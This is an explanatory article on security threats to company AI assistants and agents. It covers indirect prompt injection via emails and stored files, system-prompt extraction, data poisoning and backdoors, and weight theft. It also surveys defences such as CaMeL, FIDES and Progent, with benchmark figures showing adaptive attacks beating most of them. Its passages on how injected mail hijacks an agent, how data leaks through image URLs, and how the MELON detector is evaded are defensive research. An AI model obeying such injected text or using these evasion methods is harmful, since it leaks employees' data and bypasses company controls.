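# Attacks on AI systems in companies: prompt injection, data poisoning and access to model weights

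## AI systems in a company and the security checks applied to them

AI security in companies is the practice of keeping attackers from misleading, misusing or stealing the AI systems a business runs. It combines two older fields, computer security and adversarial machine learning. Routine tests, scans, permissions and audits come from computer security. Many of the known attacks come from adversarial machine learning, which studies how attackers can exploit a model's reliance on statistical patterns learned from data. A company needs both fields because an AI system consists of a learned model and much ordinary software around it, and attackers can target either.

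The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes voluntary technical guidance, maintains a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. The current final version is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, numbered AI 100-2 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026 the agency released a draft under the same title (NIST, 2026) that concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by calling tools such as email or search. Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026. The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition uses "AI".

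### A workplace assistant and its parts

A company might give its staff an AI assistant that reads an employee's email and the company's shared files, and that can send messages. An employee in purchasing might ask it whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date, and tell it to pass the date on to the warehouse.

A large language model (LLM), a model trained to continue text, produces the system's answer. It handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Those probabilities depend on the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. A company holds this file if it downloads an openly released model, but not if it rents a model over the internet.

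Developers first train a model by adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pre-training. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read beforehand. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller and better-chosen material, such as sample answers by human writers and human judgements about which of several answers is better. A company may fine-tune the model again on its own records.

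The remaining parts belong to the application around the model. The operator, meaning the company or vendor that set up the assistant, writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before whatever the user types. These instructions might specify whom the assistant serves and which folders it should leave alone. When the employee asks a question, a search program copies passages that look relevant from a document store into the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval, and it lets the assistant answer from last week's files without retraining. Tools are functions that search the mailbox, open a file or send a message. The model only produces text; when the text has the form of a tool call, ordinary software carries it out. The mail server accepts requests only from recognised accounts, so the assistant also holds credentials, which often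 give it much of the employee's access.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the running of such an agent into six steps. For the delivery question they would go roughly like this:

1. The agent receives the system prompt and the employee's request.
2. It may retrieve passages from the document store, say the purchase order.
3. It may reason in text about what to do next.
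4. The model generates a tool call, here a search of the mailbox for the supplier's name.
5. The surrounding software executes the call.
6. The result goes back into the model's input, and the loop returns to step 2 until the warehouse has its message.

All of this is added to one running text, the context. Wang and colleagues treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as partly trusted. That last rating is too high for many companies. If hundreds of employees and a few suppliers can add files to a shared drive, a passage retrieved from it may deserve no more trust than a stranger's email.

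A little notation makes the openings easier to see. Write *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's request, *r* for everything that retrieval and tools add, *D* for the training data and θ for the weights. At each step the model computes

P(next token | *s*, *u*, *r*; θ), where θ = Train(*D*).

An attacker who wants to steer the assistant has to change one of these terms or break into the surrounding software. Stealing the model itself requires copying θ.

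### What the attacker touches

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's capabilities are the most useful of these to a defender because they show what needs guarding. The following map classifies attacks on the assistant by capability.

| What the attacker touches | NIST's name for the capability | Typical attack |
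|---|---|---|
| The user's request (*u*) | Query access | Jailbreak; extraction of the system prompt |
| Content read at run time (*r*) | Resource control | Indirect prompt injection |
| Training data (*D*) | Training data control | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| The weights (θ), by changing them | Model control | Model poisoning; fine-tuning that removes refusals |
| The weights (θ), by copying them | Query access, or an ordinary break-in | Model extraction; theft of the file |

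Run-time content is the easiest of these for an outsider to reach, because anyone can send an email. Suppose the supplier's reply contains, below the signature, a passage worded as an instruction to the assistant. The mailbox search returns the message, the passage enters *r*, and the model, which receives data and instructions in a single stream, may act on it. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, can serve any of the three classic goals in the taxonomy. The attacker can target availability, for instance by sending the assistant into a long pointless task, integrity, by having it give the warehouse a false date, or privacy, by having it forward the contract to an outside address. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for generative systems, misuse, in which someone gets round the restrictions set by the system's owner.

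Companies also run predictive models, which classify inputs instead of generating text, such as spam filters, malware detectors and face checks at login. An attacker can target these with adversarial inputs, which are altered so that the model misclassifies them. NIST calls this evasion. Vassilev and colleagues cite the well-known cases of stop signs altered so that image classifiers took them for speed limit signs. Adversarial inputs exploit the position of the model's boundary between classes and need not contain any instruction.

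Poisoning happens earlier, sometimes long before the company buys anything. Publishers of large training sets may distribute a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. Vassilev and colleagues describe a precaution in which the publisher releases a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, and the downloader checks the content against it. This catches pages replaced after the publisher took the fingerprint, but not pages that were already malicious. Poisoned data can leave the model with a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can also build a backdoor directly into a model and offer it for download. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, since researchers have found some that survived it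 and others that survived additional safety training.

The document store falls between these classes. A planted file changes what the assistant retrieves but not the model's weights, so Vassilev and colleagues classify "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection. Wang and colleagues group retrieved content with training data, as a supply-chain route. Both choices are defensible, but for a company a planted file works much like poisoned training data, because it stays in the store and can affect every employee whose question brings it up, while a malicious email usually reaches one mailbox. It therefore makes sense to use "data poisoning" for both training data and stored documents, although deleting a planted file repairs the store but does not repair a model already trained on it.

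*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls from the American research organisation RAND, lists replication of the model, degraded performance and targeted attacks as consequences of stolen or altered weights. An attacker who has the weights can also compute which changes to an input move the output in the desired direction, and inputs found this way sometimes work on other models. Stealing the weights file differs from model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries and infers properties of the model from the replies. In the work that Vassilev and colleagues survey, extraction from commercial language models has so far been partial. Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of a hidden layer and one projection layer.

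NIST's taxonomy does not cover break-ins to the server that holds the file. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so a company that used only NIST's would find no entry for a stolen administrator password. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues more broadly that NIST's taxonomy and the lists from MITRE, a research non-profit, and OWASP, a software-security community, each cover "only slices" of the problem. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but NIST's stated scope supports its criticism on this point.

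### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, partly because the techniques overlap. A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model break its own rules, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play or an unusual encoding. In a prompt injection, a third party supplies the malicious text, and the user is often the victim.

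NIST uses the term a little more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to any untrusted input that exploits its place next to a more trusted prompt. They call the attack "direct" when the input comes from the user and "indirect" when it comes from a third party. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, and of the 37 attack papers they collected, 17 concern direct injection and 20 indirect. Anyone comparing success rates across papers has to check which type the experimenters measured.

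The narrower usage, which reserves "injection" for attacks by third parties, suits a company better because the remedies differ. If an employee jailbreaks a model, the company can log the activity, warn the employee or suspend the account, but the sender of a malicious email has no account. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough either, because a request to forward an email is ordinary when it comes from the employee and an attack only when it comes from a third party.

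Users can also do damage without a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues report that for certain models, a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts in some test combinations, and that similar requests can make a model repeat retrieved documents verbatim. An operator who puts a password in the system prompt, or lets the search program fetch files that the employee isn't allowed to open, should expect users to extract the password or the files' contents.

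### Four practices from ordinary software security

Companies had methods for finding and closing weaknesses well before they had AI assistants. Take the mail server that the assistant relies on.

A vulnerability scan is an automated check for known or likely flaws. For example, a scanner might compare the server's software version with a public list of flaws and report that an update is missing. Scans are cheap enough to repeat daily, but they seldom show whether an attacker could exploit the flaws they find.

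A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in. LIMSWiki's *Penetration test* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which describes testers using "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A tester might combine a missing software update with a reused password and end up in the finance department's mailbox. *Penetration Testing*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, classifies tests by how much the tester knows at the start. In a black-box test, the tester knows only the identity of the target. In a white-box test, the tester has full documentation and source code, and in a gray-box test, the tester starts with something like a low-privilege account. Researchers in adversarial machine learning have borrowed these terms to describe what an attacker knows about a model.

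Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which person or program may read, change or run what. It operates all the time, not only during security tests. Under its guiding principle, least privilege, each account gets only the permissions its task needs. For example, a tester who compromises an account without access to the finance mailbox cannot use that account to open it.

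A security audit compares what a company does with what a law, standard or its own policy requires. The auditor may ask for the list of people with administrator rights and check that it includes no former employees. Audits can draw on tests. The payment card industry's standard, for example, requires regular penetration tests. Souppaya and Scarfone's (2008) NIST guide to security testing lists both finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance as purposes of technical tests. A company can comply with every requirement and still have a vulnerability that no requirement mentions.

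### AI as the thing tested and as the tester

AI has two roles in each of these practices. NIST separates them in its preliminary draft Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines that was open for comment until 30 January 2026. The focus area "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, and "Defend" covers using AI in a company's own cyber defence. A third area, "Thwart", deals with attackers who use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives customer service systems that handle the first contact with a customer as an example under "Secure". The workplace assistant also belongs there.

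Some established security checks work better than others on the assistant. Access control works best, since ordinary permissions can govern credentials and weight files. RAND's catalogue recommends role-based restrictions, encryption, and storage on secure servers instead of local devices. Scanning works less well. Vassilev and colleagues accept that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but they call for new methods to detect poisoned models. A backdoor is a pattern among the weights, and no list of known software flaws describes it. Tests of the model's behaviour, the nearest equivalent to a penetration test, can underestimate what an attacker with more time or luck would find. Their results also apply only to the time of testing, because a new attack or further training can change them.

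As a tool, AI can do part of the work in all four practices. It can probe a network, look for flaws in code, flag a suspicious login or sort audit evidence. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, Poireault (2026) reported in August that NIST wanted to adapt the National Vulnerability Database, its public catalogue of software flaws, to AI-powered vulnerability research. Later that month, in *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*, Vance (2026) described a draft guide to using AI for analysis and reporting under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, tasks that are close to an auditor's desk work.

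An AI system can be both a security tool and a target, so a company that buys one for its defence has another system to protect. An AI penetration tester reads text from the systems it probes and may hold powerful credentials, so it is open to prompt injection for the same reasons as the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar problem with language models that screen other models for attacks. Attackers can also target the screening model, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

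Each kind of evidence about these attacks and defences has limits. Analysing a system's design can show what an attack could reach, but not how often it would succeed. Controlled experiments measure success rates, but only for the attacks that the experimenters tried. Field trials use real networks, but usually only a few. Case reports establish that a flaw existed in a real product, but give little indication of how common such flaws are. Incident counts and surveys miss incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed. Expert security reviews depend on judgement about attackers whose abilities are partly secret, and an audit covers only its agreed scope at the time it was done.

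## Why prompt injection is possible and what system design can limit

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the retrieved material as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where the supplier's email begins and ends, but they are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the weights θ encode about them. No separate program processes the sequence first to determine that the model may use the email as information but may not follow instructions in it.

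Databases have a parser that separates instructions from data. Applications send them commands in a language called SQL, and a poorly written web application builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change the command, which is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this. The application sends the command with an empty slot, and the database parses it and then inserts the visitor's text into the slot. Because the parsing is already finished, the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

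### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for translation made the model do something else instead of translating it. On 12 September the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) traces the name to SQL injection, because in both cases developers combine trusted and untrusted text.

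In 2022, the attacker was usually the person typing the prompt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with the indirect variant, in which a third party plants the instructions. This is much worse for a company, because someone who tricks a chatbot into writing nonsense mostly wastes their own time, while a stranger whose email tricks an assistant can use another person's mailbox.

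In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. Engineers can enforce the separation between instructions and data in a database, but a language model processes both as tokens and has no built-in distinction between them. Because the names are similar, security staff who trained on SQL injection may wait for a product that fixes the problem. David C recommends treating the risk as permanent and reducing its likelihood and impact, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

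The argument is convincing for today's models but less secure as a prediction, since someone might design a model with a real boundary between instructions and data. Even a perfect boundary would leave a difficulty that databases don't have. A database never has a good reason to execute what a visitor typed into the name field, but an employee may ask the assistant to carry out the to-do items in a colleague's email. The email is data, and the employee wants the assistant to follow the instructions in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes this point and asks for a deterministic way to decide when an agent may safely follow a new instruction, in addition to a way to separate instructions from data.

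### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can try to teach the model the missing distinction. In instruction hierarchy training, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model learns to prioritize messages with higher privilege. The training examples contain conflicts, for example between the system prompt and a web page, and the developers reward answers that follow the system prompt.

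StruQ and SecAlign, two methods by Chen and colleagues, concentrate on the line between request and data. StruQ puts each in its own marked section, removes any copies of the markers from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge them, and fine-tunes the model on examples where the data section contains an instruction that the correct answer ignores. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to the same contaminated input *x*. One answer, *y*₊, does what the user asked, and the other, *y*₋, does what the injected text asked. Training then widens the gap

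log P(*y*₊ | *x*; θ) − log P(*y*₋ | *x*; θ)

compared with the model's starting point, on average over the training examples. A wide gap on those examples makes a wide gap on similar inputs likely. It does not establish one for every *x*, and the attacker gets to choose *x*. This is the whole difference from a parameterised query, whose protection does not depend on the input resembling anything.

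*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives a small example of the effect. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model cut the injection success rate from 4.2% to 0.9% on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking work with planted injections. After further training on preferred answers, none of the injections in this test succeeded, but the model completed slightly fewer tasks.

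Training a model to resist prompt injection is useful, but no company should rely on it to protect a system such as payroll. Willison is scathing about filters that catch 99% of attacks, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls instruction hierarchies "probabilistic at best" and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences of this kind. Lowering the probability of success still makes attacks easier to detect. An attacker who needs forty emails to find one that works gives the company thirty-nine chances to notice, provided that somebody logs failed tool calls and looks at them, as David C advises.

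### What a fooled agent can reach

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. In Norm Hardy's 1988 example, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output there under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote that file. Engineers can repair such a compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that a company should judge the impact of prompt injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

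Willison identified three conditions for data theft, usually called the "lethal trifecta", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. The agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. The purchasing assistant meets all three, since it reads the employee's mailbox, receives mail from anyone and sends messages. Removing any one of the conditions blocks this kind of theft. The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because data can leave without the agent visibly sending anything. In one attack that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes, the application displayed an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data, and requesting the image delivered the data to the attacker's server.

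Meta turned the conditions into a "Rule of Two" for builders, which says that an agent should have no more than two of the properties in any one session without human approval. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor whose talk Poireault reports on, considers both ideas helpful but incomplete, and says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete files could do damage without access to anything private.

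Least privilege for an agent starts with its credentials. If the assistant logs in as the employee, a successful injection can use all of the employee's access. A company can instead give the assistant its own account, which can read only one mailbox and two folders, send only to internal addresses, and use a credential that expires when the task ends. Fogel recommends short-lived credentials for this reason. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can also send the attacker's email. The right permissions also change with each request, so a developer can't list them once, as they could for a phone app with a single purpose.

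David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a closely related rule with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The paper compares two agents that run the same fixed plan under the same monitor. In the first, the model may follow injected instructions, and in the second it never does. The first agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can use it to tell apart only those secrets that they could also tell apart using the second. For example, if an assistant already sends an employee's free times to anyone who asks, an injection that makes it send them leaks nothing extra. If the injection makes it send a password reset code as well, the attacker learns a secret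 that the second agent would not have revealed.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence". If the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back, then every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, at a moment that does not depend on the secrets. Placement turns out to matter a good deal:

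- A fence after both the untrusted email and the private record leaves a gap in which the injected call can go out with the record.
- A fence between the two protects the record but not data already in the agent's memory.
- Only a fence before the first untrusted read closes the gap.

The restrictions kept the assistant from completing the delivery task, because it could no longer message the warehouse after reading the supplier's email. Dongol's definition does not count this failure, since the uninjected agent works under the same restrictions and fails too. Even a monitor that refused every action would therefore satisfy the definition.

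### Asking a person first

Human approval restores some of the lost usefulness. The assistant prepares the message and the employee clicks to send it. The security of this step depends on what the approval covers. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply and the monitor then allows the next outgoing message, whatever it contains. An injected message can use up that permission before the real reply goes out. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, the injected message fails unless it is identical to the reply. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether it was identical.

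The weak point of human approval is the person, because someone who sees thirty requests a day starts clicking yes out of habit. Willison notes that this happens to careful people too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. One remedy is to ask less often. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) rates tools by the harm they could do. Writing a file is rated 3, sending an email 5 and running a system command 8. Calls rated 8 or more always need approval, and calls rated 3 or more need it once the session has taken in untrusted content. This limits requests to the riskier calls, but in the paper's set-up 40% of harmless sessions take in untrusted content, and in those the employee would have to approve even the saving of a file. For an assistant that mainly reads email, the share would be close to 100%.

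### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Better designs deliberately give up some generality to limit what an injection can do. The patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) all stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. The most developed of these designs is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes using one model that plans and never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text and has no tools.

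For the delivery question, CaMeL's planning model might write this short program:

```
mail = search_mailbox(sender="supplier", about="delivery")
date = ask_reader("Which delivery date is confirmed?", mail, output=Date)
send_message(to="warehouse", text=date)
```

1. **The plan.** The planning model writes the program from the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. Nobody has opened the supplier's email yet, so nothing in it can affect which tools the program calls or in what order.
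2. **The search.** An interpreter, an ordinary program that executes the plan line by line, runs the mailbox search. It attaches tags to the result that record where the email came from and who may read it.
3. **The reading.** The second model reads the email and has to return a date. It has no tools. If the email contains an injected instruction, the most it can do is change the value of `date`.
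4. **The inheritance.** The interpreter knows that `date` was computed from `mail`, so it copies the tags across.
5. **The check.** Before `send_message` runs, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. The interpreter can also put a doubtful call to the employee.

The tags fix a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send the date to the haulier named in the supplier's email. The plan would be sound, but the second model would supply the address, and an attacker who controls the email could substitute a different one. Under Dual LLM, the message would go to that address. In CaMeL, the address carries a tag showing that it came from an outside source, so the policy can block the message.

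In the original example, the employee supplies the recipient, but the check can still fail because of who may read the email. If the company's policy counts only an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, the warehouse isn't among them. Someone has to decide that colleagues may see delivery dates, write that rule in code, and keep it up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden. The tool descriptions also take work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the company has to document every output format in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output first.

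CaMeL guarantees that injected text cannot add, remove or reorder the planned calls, provided that the interpreter is sound and the user's request is not malicious. The policy separately limits where data may go. Neither protection ensures that the data is true, so if the email gives a false date, the warehouse receives a correctly tagged but false date.

The policies also examine one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to end up resolved or escalated, a rule that no check on a single call can express. A plan may also run for a long time before it reaches a step the policy forbids. The paper's extension translates the whole plan into a model of its possible paths and checks it before any tool runs. Because the translation simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

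### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, comes from Microsoft and keeps the idea of separation while letting the planner work step by step. Every piece of data has two labels, one for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for the set of people who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces is untrusted if one of them is, and its readers are the people who may read all of them:

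readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. Without reading the text, the planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a second model, which has no tools, extract information from it. FIDES allows a tool call with real consequences only if it comes from a trusted context, and it allows a call to send information only to people whom the information's label permits to read it.

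Some tasks depend on the email's content. If the employee says "if the supplier is late, order from someone else", the planner has to find out whether the supplier is late. FIDES allows the second model to answer with only yes or no, which leaves no room for an injected instruction, and a company can permit the planner to act on that answer. An attacker who controls the email can still change the answer. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that such designs are valuable because the model has to withstand manipulation only on small, well-defined sub-tasks, instead of on anything a stranger might write.

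*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls an agent's tool calls from outside, without changing the agent. Its policies are lists of rules about tool names and arguments, such as "allow Slack messages if the recipient is Alice". Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule is blocked. Because the right rules depend on the task, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any untrusted text arrives, and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

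An attacker might influence those proposals, so Progent checks them. Write A(*P*) for the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, tests whether

A(*P*_new) ⊆ A(*P*_old).

A new policy that only removes permissions takes effect automatically. Someone has to approve any other change, so the agent can't gain a permission silently. In AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, so this limits approval fatigue far better than asking about every email.

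That leaves the approver with the hard cases. The agent needs a new permission both when a colleague's to-do list requires a Slack message and when an injected instruction requires an email to a stranger, and both requests arrive by the same route. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The solver prevents the first problem only if the approver refuses the right requests. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion of permissions automatically, as a worst case. This switched off the guarantee, so the low attack rates they report there show only how well a language model writes policies.

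| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects the tool calls | A program that the planner writes before any untrusted text arrives | A planner that sees variable names in place of untrusted text | The ordinary agent, which reads everything |
| What the check examines | Source and permitted readers of each argument | Integrity and permitted readers of the call and its arguments | Tool name and argument values |
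| Guarantee | Injected text cannot add or reorder calls | No call runs that breaks the label policy | No new permission without approval |
| Main assumptions | Correct policies and documented tool outputs | Correct labels and policies | A tight first policy and a careful approver |
| Not covered | False values inside permitted calls | Leaks through the choice or timing of calls | Misuse of permitted calls; misleading text answers |

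All of these guarantees assume that every action passes through the check. Dongol lists ways real deployments break such assumptions: the monitor may not control the browser, memory may carry untrusted text from one session into the next, or a "trusted" calendar may accept invitations from outsiders. The theorems also assume that a plan exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. They don't cover an agent that picks each step as it goes, like the six-step loop that Wang and colleagues describe.

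### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how much FIDES reduces an agent's performance on AgentDojo. They compared an undefended agent, the same agent under policy checks, and FIDES under policy checks. All three used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and none was under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right next step depends on what the agent reads.

| Task set | Undefended | Policy checks alone | FIDES with policy checks | Depends on content |
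|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four sets, task completion fell from about 84% to 50%. The paper's headline claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks compares it with the agent under policy checks alone. The checks provided the protection. With them on, no injection succeeded against any of the agents, compared with 152 against the undefended one, while FIDES with the checks off still let 21 through. The variables and the second model recover part of the usefulness lost to the checks.

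Some of the loss comes from the model. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names, and with OpenAI's o1 the travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, and current ones would presumably lose less. But many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy is designed to refuse this, so a better model won't help with those tasks. The experiment also favored FIDES, because the experimenters marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, while a company has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

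Results get worse when it is unclear what a tool call will do. A policy can check the recipient of `send_message`, but a click on a screen might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop through screenshots. The plan has to cover every pop-up and failed click in advance, so the average plan grew to 41 tool calls, against 5 in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It ran without policies on data, because a click gives them nothing specific to check, and an attacker could still mislead the reading model into choosing a harmful branch of the approved plan.

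Command lines raise a similar problem, since a single tool accepts almost any text. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and CaMeL-style controls, both adapted to a command-line agent, and in nine of ten comparisons could not distinguish the attack rate from that of the undefended agent. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable measurements. The experimenters stress that the adaptations were their own; more careful ones might do better. Still, the result shows that a design's guarantee for one set of tools is little evidence that it will protect another.

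How well a defence works depends as much on the task as on the defence itself. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on work in which the agent must act on what it reads, and found that none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some defences that enforce limits on actions tripled the running cost, or kept the agent safe by refusing early. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much the user leaves open, and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content required. People commonly delegate this way. If an employee types "deal with my inbox", CaMeL has nothing to plan from, Progent has no basis for a tight first policy, and FIDES would have to block most of the actions requested in the emails.

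## Prompt injection under controlled attack

The success rate of prompt injection in an experiment depends heavily on the attacker. Meta SecAlign, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to resist injections, followed 2% of the injections in a fixed test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran an automated search for new injections on the same benchmark and succeeded in 96% of cases. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a small text generator that learned by trial and error succeeded in about 22%. A company that had seen only the 2% figure might have considered the model safe enough to process email from strangers.

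The attack success rate is the share of test scenarios in which the attacker reached the goal. It also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets per scenario, which ranges from one to hundreds across experiments. Some researchers instead divide successful attempts by all attempts, which usually gives a much lower figure for the same model.

### A fixed set of attacks

*AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark behind many of these figures, pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 security cases. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the benchmark inserts a message into the bill that poses as an urgent request from the user to send money elsewhere. After the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated bank account to see whether the money moved. This is more reliable than judging the agent's reply, because an agent may report a payment that it never made.

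A static attack uses the same wording against every model and defence. Researchers can rerun it easily, but a low success rate may have little to do with the defence. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's built-in attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence added to that model would have seemed highly effective. A defence can also succeed just by recognising the familiar wording. AgentDojo's developers warned about this from the start and meant the benchmark as a framework for adding new attacks, but many researchers kept testing with the old ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that static attacks no longer worked on new frontier models by mid-2025.

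*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes how the US government's AI testing institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack that testers developed for this model succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

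An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the target responds. Nasr and colleagues describe this as a loop. The attacker writes some injections, scores them by running them against the defended model, selects the most promising and updates the method for writing the next batch. A person or a language model can write the injections.

Nasr and colleagues ran such attacks on twelve published defences. Attack success rates in the original evaluations were near zero for most of them, but most now failed more than 90% of the time. Ten of the defences deal with prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect mainly against jailbreaks and failed in 98% and 100% of cases respectively.

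| Approach | Defences | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt, by marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both, compared with as little as 1% for static attacks |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100% and 96% |
| Screening text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
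| Checking for interference with a hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it works |

Most of the attacks that defeated the trained models imitated a system message. Such text evidently did not resemble the training examples closely enough.

MELON detects injections by running the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the material rather than the user. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that applies only when the task is something other than a summary, so the second run doesn't make the injected call and MELON finds no match.

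On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human entrants in an online contest with more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, but an attacker can also recruit help.

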